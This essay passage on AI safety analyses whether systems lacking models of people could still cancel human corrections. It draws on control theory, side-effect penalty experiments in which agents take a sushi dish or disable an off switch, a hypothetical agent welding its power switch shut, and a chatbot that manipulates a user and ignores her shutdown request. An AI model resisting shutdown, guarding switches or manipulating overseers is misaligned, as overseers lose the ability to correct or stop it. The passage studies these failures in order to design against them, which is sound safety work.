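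A robot can limit the harm from misclassifying contact by responding cautiously when its classifier is unsure. Mohammad, Muscheid and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots*, distinguish accidental collisions, after which the robot should move back, from accidental clamping of part of a person's body, after which it should open the joint. If the classification is too uncertain, the robot switches to a mode in which it supports its own weight but can otherwise be moved freely. A robot that could not tell whether a push was a correction might do the same, so that the person could at least move it out of the way.

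### What this requires

Each method for learning from a push contains a model of how people act, however simple. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people push in roughly the direction that improves the robot's score. The confidence estimate relies on people not wasting effort, and Wang and Fitzgerald assume that people step in when things have been getting worse. Without some such assumption, the robot has no basis for treating a push as more likely under one objective than another, so it can't learn from the push what the person wants. A machine deliberately built without any model of human behaviour could not use these methods.

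Contact classifiers need less knowledge of people. The network that Lippi and colleagues trained has no variable for what a person wants or believes, and nobody had to write down a theory of how people push. But it learned from labelled examples of human contact how the force of a deliberate push usually differs from that of a bump, which is still a model of human behaviour, although a very narrow one. Designers who want to keep knowledge of people out of a system so that it can't deceive or manipulate anyone might accept this model, because it would be almost useless for either purpose. If they excluded all data about people, however, the system would have no examples from which to learn the difference.

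## Could a system with no concept of people cancel their corrections?

A system without any data about people could not learn to recognise corrections, but it could still cancel many of them. It could undo the effect of a push by sensing that effect and acting against it, without knowing what caused the push. Other corrections, such as cutting its power, are much harder for it to counteract.

### Controlling what the sensors report

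William Powers made a similar argument about human beings. His perceptual control theory treats behaviour as feedback control, in which living things act to keep what they sense close to an internal reference. *Perceptual Control Theory at 40* (Powers, 1994) gives the example of a driver staying in lane. Crosswinds, bumps, a sloping road and soft tyres all push the car sideways. The driver watches the car's position on the road and turns the wheel to bring it back. She responds to the combined effect of these forces and doesn't need to know any of them separately.

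*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) expresses this in algebra that closely resembles the sensitivity function. The algebra depends on the loop gain, which measures how strongly a signal affects itself after one trip around the loop. With a loop gain of 99, only 1% of a steady disturbance remains in the sensed value.

When the loop gain is large, the system's action almost exactly mirrors the disturbance. This leads to a mistake that Powers and colleagues call the "behavioural illusion". An observer who sees the driver steer left whenever the wind blows from the left may conclude that she is reacting to the wind, though she might not have noticed it. A robot that controls only the position of its arm would press harder whenever a person does, so an observer could easily make the same mistake and conclude that it is fighting her.

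One of their demonstrations suggests how to find out what a system controls. Separate disturbances make a ball on a screen drift sideways, change shape and tilt. The participant chooses one of these to hold steady, using a mouse that affects all three equally. A program then almost always identifies the choice from how the variables correlate. The mouse movements correlate best with the two aspects the participant is ignoring, because they cancel most of the variation in the one being held steady. Operators could test a machine in a similar way, by disturbing several quantities and seeing which ones hardly change. The machine would probably cancel corrections to those quantities too.

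Powers acknowledged in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (1993) that this is a minority view as a theory of behaviour in general, but the conclusion about machines follows from the algebra alone.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, considers an experiment in which a subject has to keep a cursor on a mark. If the subject instead keeps it a fixed distance to one side, the experimenter can only stop the experiment and persuade the subject to aim for the mark. Nobody can set a living thing's reference directly from outside, whereas the user of a machine normally can. People can't persuade a machine that has no concept of them, so it is especially important that they can set its reference directly.

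### Returning to a target

A system can cancel what people do without having a separate controller. In AI safety, an "optimizing system" can mean any physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A tree fits this definition, even though it has no concept of people. If a gardener cuts off a branch, the tree keeps growing towards its full size.

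A short computer program is a simpler example. It finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate *x* to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller:

new *x* = *x* − 0.05 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

Suppose someone who wants the square root of 3 pauses the program and changes the estimate to 1.73. One step later the estimate is 1.39, and after another step it is 1.41, the square root of 2. To get the square root of 3, she has to replace the 2 in the formula with a 3, which amounts to changing the reference.

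How well a system withstands disturbances therefore doesn't determine how easily someone can give it a new target. The program recovers from any reasonable change to its estimate, yet a single keystroke gives it a new target. A tree also recovers from a lot of damage, but someone would have to alter the DNA in all its cells to make it grow leaves of a different shape.

This definition is so broad that it arguably includes a metal bar whose temperature evens out after someone heats one end. Even a very simple system can thus return to its target, but the definition alone doesn't establish how strong a disturbance the system can overcome.

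### Sushi on a conveyor belt

A system can also interfere with people because of a rule that was supposed to make it safer. An AI that has to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its reward doesn't mention vases. To discourage such side effects, designers can subtract a penalty for changing the surroundings:

total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s*′).

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and *d* measures the difference between them. The constant *β* sets the size of the penalty.

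*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests several penalties in a grid world that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry customer eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Stepping onto the dish's square takes the dish off the belt, and the agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it does this.

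An obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. One of the penalties measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can never again reach a state that includes it. If 40 of 100 possible states include the dish, its loss could add as much as 0.4 to the penalty, no matter who caused the loss. The agent can avoid this increase by taking the dish away from the customer.

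The agents with this penalty did so. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Each agent was essentially a table listing the estimated value of every action in every state. The table represented the customer only by the dish disappearing at the end of the belt. If the dish had fallen into a bin instead, the agent would have had the same reason to take it.

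*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows how easily this incentive arises. In the paper, an agent gets extra reward for staying able to do other tasks later. The paper says the agent has an interference incentive if it could get more of this extra reward by departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing, even when its current task gives no reward.

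Their simplest example has two states, which could stand for a dish before and after someone eats it. Let *F*₀ be the probability that a later task requires an uneaten dish, *F*₁ the probability that it requires an eaten one, and *γ* the discount factor. If the agent holds on to the dish, both tasks remain possible, since it can still let someone eat it one step later. If it does nothing, the task that needs an uneaten dish becomes impossible. Interfering pays whenever

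*F*₀ > (1 − *γ*)*F*₁.

With *γ* = 0.99, this is true unless the later task is at least 100 times as likely to require an eaten dish as an uneaten one.

The remedy is to compare the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had followed the default policy. The customer would have eaten the dish anyway, so the agent loses nothing by allowing it. In the 2020 tests, agents without this comparison interfered once per trial when they calculated the extra reward exactly, and 0.64 times on average when a neural network estimated it. With the comparison, these figures fell to 0 and 0.05. The agent only has to predict what would happen under the default policy, so a system with no concept of people can learn not to interfere with them, if its designers foresee the problem.

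But comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing can cause other problems. In another of the 2018 tests, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it broke. Under some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed, because the vase would have broken without its intervention. With this comparison, some versions also led the agent to disable an off switch, which it left alone when the baseline was the starting state. Those versions penalised only lost options, and disabling the switch presumably gave the agent more options.

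Even a perfect penalty would not remove the agent's task-related reasons to interfere. An agent whose job was to keep the dish on the belt would still have a reason to stop the customer from taking it.

### What a system can and cannot cancel

A system can cancel an input only if it has an actuator that can produce the opposite effect. Engineers call a disturbance "matched" if it enters the plant through the same channel as the controller's command. A push along the arm's rail is matched, so the motor can cancel it. If a hand pushes with 10 N at 60° to the rail, 5 N acts along it, and the motor can't oppose the component perpendicular to the rail. A system can sometimes undo an unmatched disturbance later by a different route. For example, a robot on two driven wheels can't push itself sideways, but it can turn and drive back to where it was.

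In theory, a controller can cancel a matched disturbance completely. Integral sliding mode control, which rapidly switches the command to oppose any departure from a planned motion, can keep a machine on its undisturbed path from the start if the designers know the machine's initial state and an upper limit on the disturbance. A person could then push as hard as that limit allows without changing the machine's motion.

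Real actuators have limited strength and speed. A motor that can produce at most 100 N will give way to a steady push of 150 N, however accurately the controller estimates the push. The algebra of Powers and colleagues describes the state a system settles into, so it applies only to disturbances that change slowly compared with the system's reactions. In their tracking experiment, people took about 0.13 seconds to respond to a movement on the screen. A jerk lasting 0.05 seconds would be over before a system with that delay began to resist it.

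The controller also has to keep running, and with the same target. These conditions give very different results for the ways in which a person might correct a machine:

| Correction | Can the actuators oppose it? | Does the controller keep running? | Can the system cancel it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Usually, if it acts along a direction the motors can control | Yes | Yes, within its strength and speed |
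| Blocked path | Only if the obstacle can be moved | Yes | Sometimes, by pushing through or going around |
| Changed reference | No, because the controller follows the new reference | Yes | No, unless another part of the system restores the old one |
| Overridden action | Only if the override is partial | Yes | Often, by resuming its task when the override ends |
| Power cut | No | No | No |
| Retraining | No | Not in its old form | No |

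The entry for a changed reference matters because many machines have several layers of control loops. In Powers's theory, a higher loop sets the reference of a lower one to control something else. Suppose a delivery robot has to travel 60 m in 120 seconds, so its scheduling program sets a speed of 0.5 m/s. At the start, an operator thinks this is too fast and reduces the speed to 0.2 m/s. A minute later the robot has covered only 12 m and has 60 seconds left to travel the other 48 m. If the scheduler regains control of the speed, it sets 0.8 m/s, which is faster than before she intervened. She changed the reference of the speed loop, and the resulting delay was a disturbance to the scheduling loop. To slow the robot for good, she would have to change the arrival time or set a speed limit that the scheduler could not raise.

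An operator can also change a machine's behaviour by tampering with its sensors. If a thermostat reads 3 °C too low, the heating will keep the room 3 °C warmer than the setting. The controller cannot cancel this error, because it holds the reading steady and has no other measure of the temperature.

### Preventing a correction in advance

A machine can't do anything once it has lost power, so it would have to act earlier, for example by disabling the switch. That takes a prediction, but the prediction may be very simple. The sushi agent also had to act in advance, because it couldn't bring back a dish that the customer had eaten. It had learned only that dishes disappear at the end of the belt.

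An agent that learns purely by trial and error would first have to experience some power cuts and then continue training. A system that plans with a physical model wouldn't need this experience if the model included the system's power supply, because it could work out that an open switch would end its progress towards the target. It might represent the operator only as a 1% chance per hour that the switch opens. It would then calculate that a 100-hour task had only a 37% chance of finishing without interruption, which could be enough reason to weld the switch shut.

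A system with no concept of people is still easier to correct in some ways than one that understands its operator. It can learn to block methods of correction that it has encountered or can predict physically, but it has little basis for predicting new ones. If it has linked interruptions to a switch, for example, it might guard the switch but be unprepared for the operator to pull out the plug. A system that understood that she wanted it to stop could expect her to try something else, and could try to talk her out of it or hide what it was doing.

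### AI without human models

This affects how much safety to expect from leaving out human models, as Kumar and Garrabrant propose. Besides the benefits for inspecting the system and guarding against manipulation, their post, *Thoughts on Human Models*, considers mistakes in building it. If a bug reversed the sign of its objective, a system meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but one with an accurate model of human values might pursue whatever people most want to avoid. Someone could also extort a system that cares about what people value by threatening those things, which would not work on a system with no such values.

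These are good reasons to expect less deception and fewer harms aimed specifically at people, but not less resistance to correction, because a system can cancel a push or guard a switch without any concept of people. The post lists side-effect penalties among the lines of research that don't rely on human models, but the sushi agent shows that even these penalties can make a system work against what people are doing if the designers choose the wrong baseline.

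Leaving out human models also rules out methods that infer a person's objective from a push, so the system can't extend the correction to similar situations. Designers can partly make up for this by letting people change the reference directly, but then the designers have to anticipate what people will need to change.

Keeping a system ignorant of people may be difficult. Even a transit system's design depends on how people travel, and the post points out that abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever made them. A system can also learn about its supervisors from their feedback. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world, so language-model agents are poor candidates for this approach.

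A system that can predict when people will intervene, but doesn't understand why, could be worse than one that knows nothing about people. The post makes the related point that designers should model humans very well if modelling them is a good idea, and otherwise not at all. Leaving out human models seems most promising for a system with a narrow technical task, whose operators can reach its reference and power supply while the system can affect neither.

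### What human control requires

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines what it takes for a person to stay in control of a system she can ask to shut down. In the model, the agent first makes a decision *D*₁, and the person then decides whether to request a shutdown (*H* = 0 if she does). The agent next makes a second decision *D*₂, then either shuts down (*S* = 0) or continues. *U* is the value of the outcome to the person, with zero as neutral.

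Their example is a chatbot that earns reward for keeping people in conversation. At *D*₁, it can manipulate a user who would otherwise want to leave. At *D*₂, it can either obey her request to stop or open a new window and carry on talking.

They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience:** the agent always shuts down if the person asks it to, written *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this has to hold even for requests she would not normally make.
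- **Vigilance:** the person requests a shutdown whenever the information she has implies that stopping would be better than continuing. The agent must not prevent this, for example by misleading her.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off than neutral on average. Otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Such an agent has an expected value of at least zero to the person, because she asks it to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and it does. Suppose that continuing is worth +1 half the time and −3 the other half, while stopping is worth 0. If all three requirements are met and she never asks it to stop unnecessarily, the average is 0.5. If the agent keeps her from noticing half of the bad cases, the average falls to −0.25, even though it obeys every request she makes.

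Carey and Everitt also compare obeying a person with correctly guessing what she wants. A chatbot could manipulate a user into requesting the opposite of what is good for her and then do the opposite of what she requests. She would get the right result only while the chatbot's guess about what she wants was correct. If she came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would go on disobeying her. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to leaving the person in control even when her values and behaviour change, as long as those changes don't make her less vigilant.

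A machine with no concept of people can be obedient, because in the model a request can shut the machine down directly, as when someone pulls the plug. The designers then have to ensure that nothing the machine does at *D*₁ can break this connection. That is harder with more advanced systems, which might already have handed their work to other programs or be running an electricity network that would fail without them. Carey and Everitt therefore think obedience requires the agent to understand what shutting down involves.

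Vigilance depends on the person as well as the machine. The bystander could see where the robot arm was heading, so she was vigilant without its help. If a system's work is harder to follow, it may have to keep people informed, which requires some idea of what they know. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three requirements. But vigilance and caution are defined by what is good for the person, so the agent would need much of the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant want to leave out. For caution, Carey and Everitt suggest approximating this knowledge with penalties for side effects, including the kinds tested in the sushi restaurant.

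An older proposal, causal indifference, asks for less knowledge of people. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[*R*ₙ | do(*H* = 1)] + E[*R*ₛ | do(*H* = 0)],

where *R*ₙ is the reward for its normal task and *R*ₛ the reward for shutting down. It prepares for both possibilities as if it had no influence over which one occurs, so it gains nothing by guarding the switch or discouraging anyone from using it. This requires a variable for the request but none for the person who makes it. However, the agent has no incentive to make sure that the person knows enough to use the switch when she should.

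These results cover only the inputs that designers have defined as requests. The bystander's grab would count as a request only if the designers had connected it to the arm's stop function, perhaps with a force threshold like the one that disconnects the A300's autopilot.
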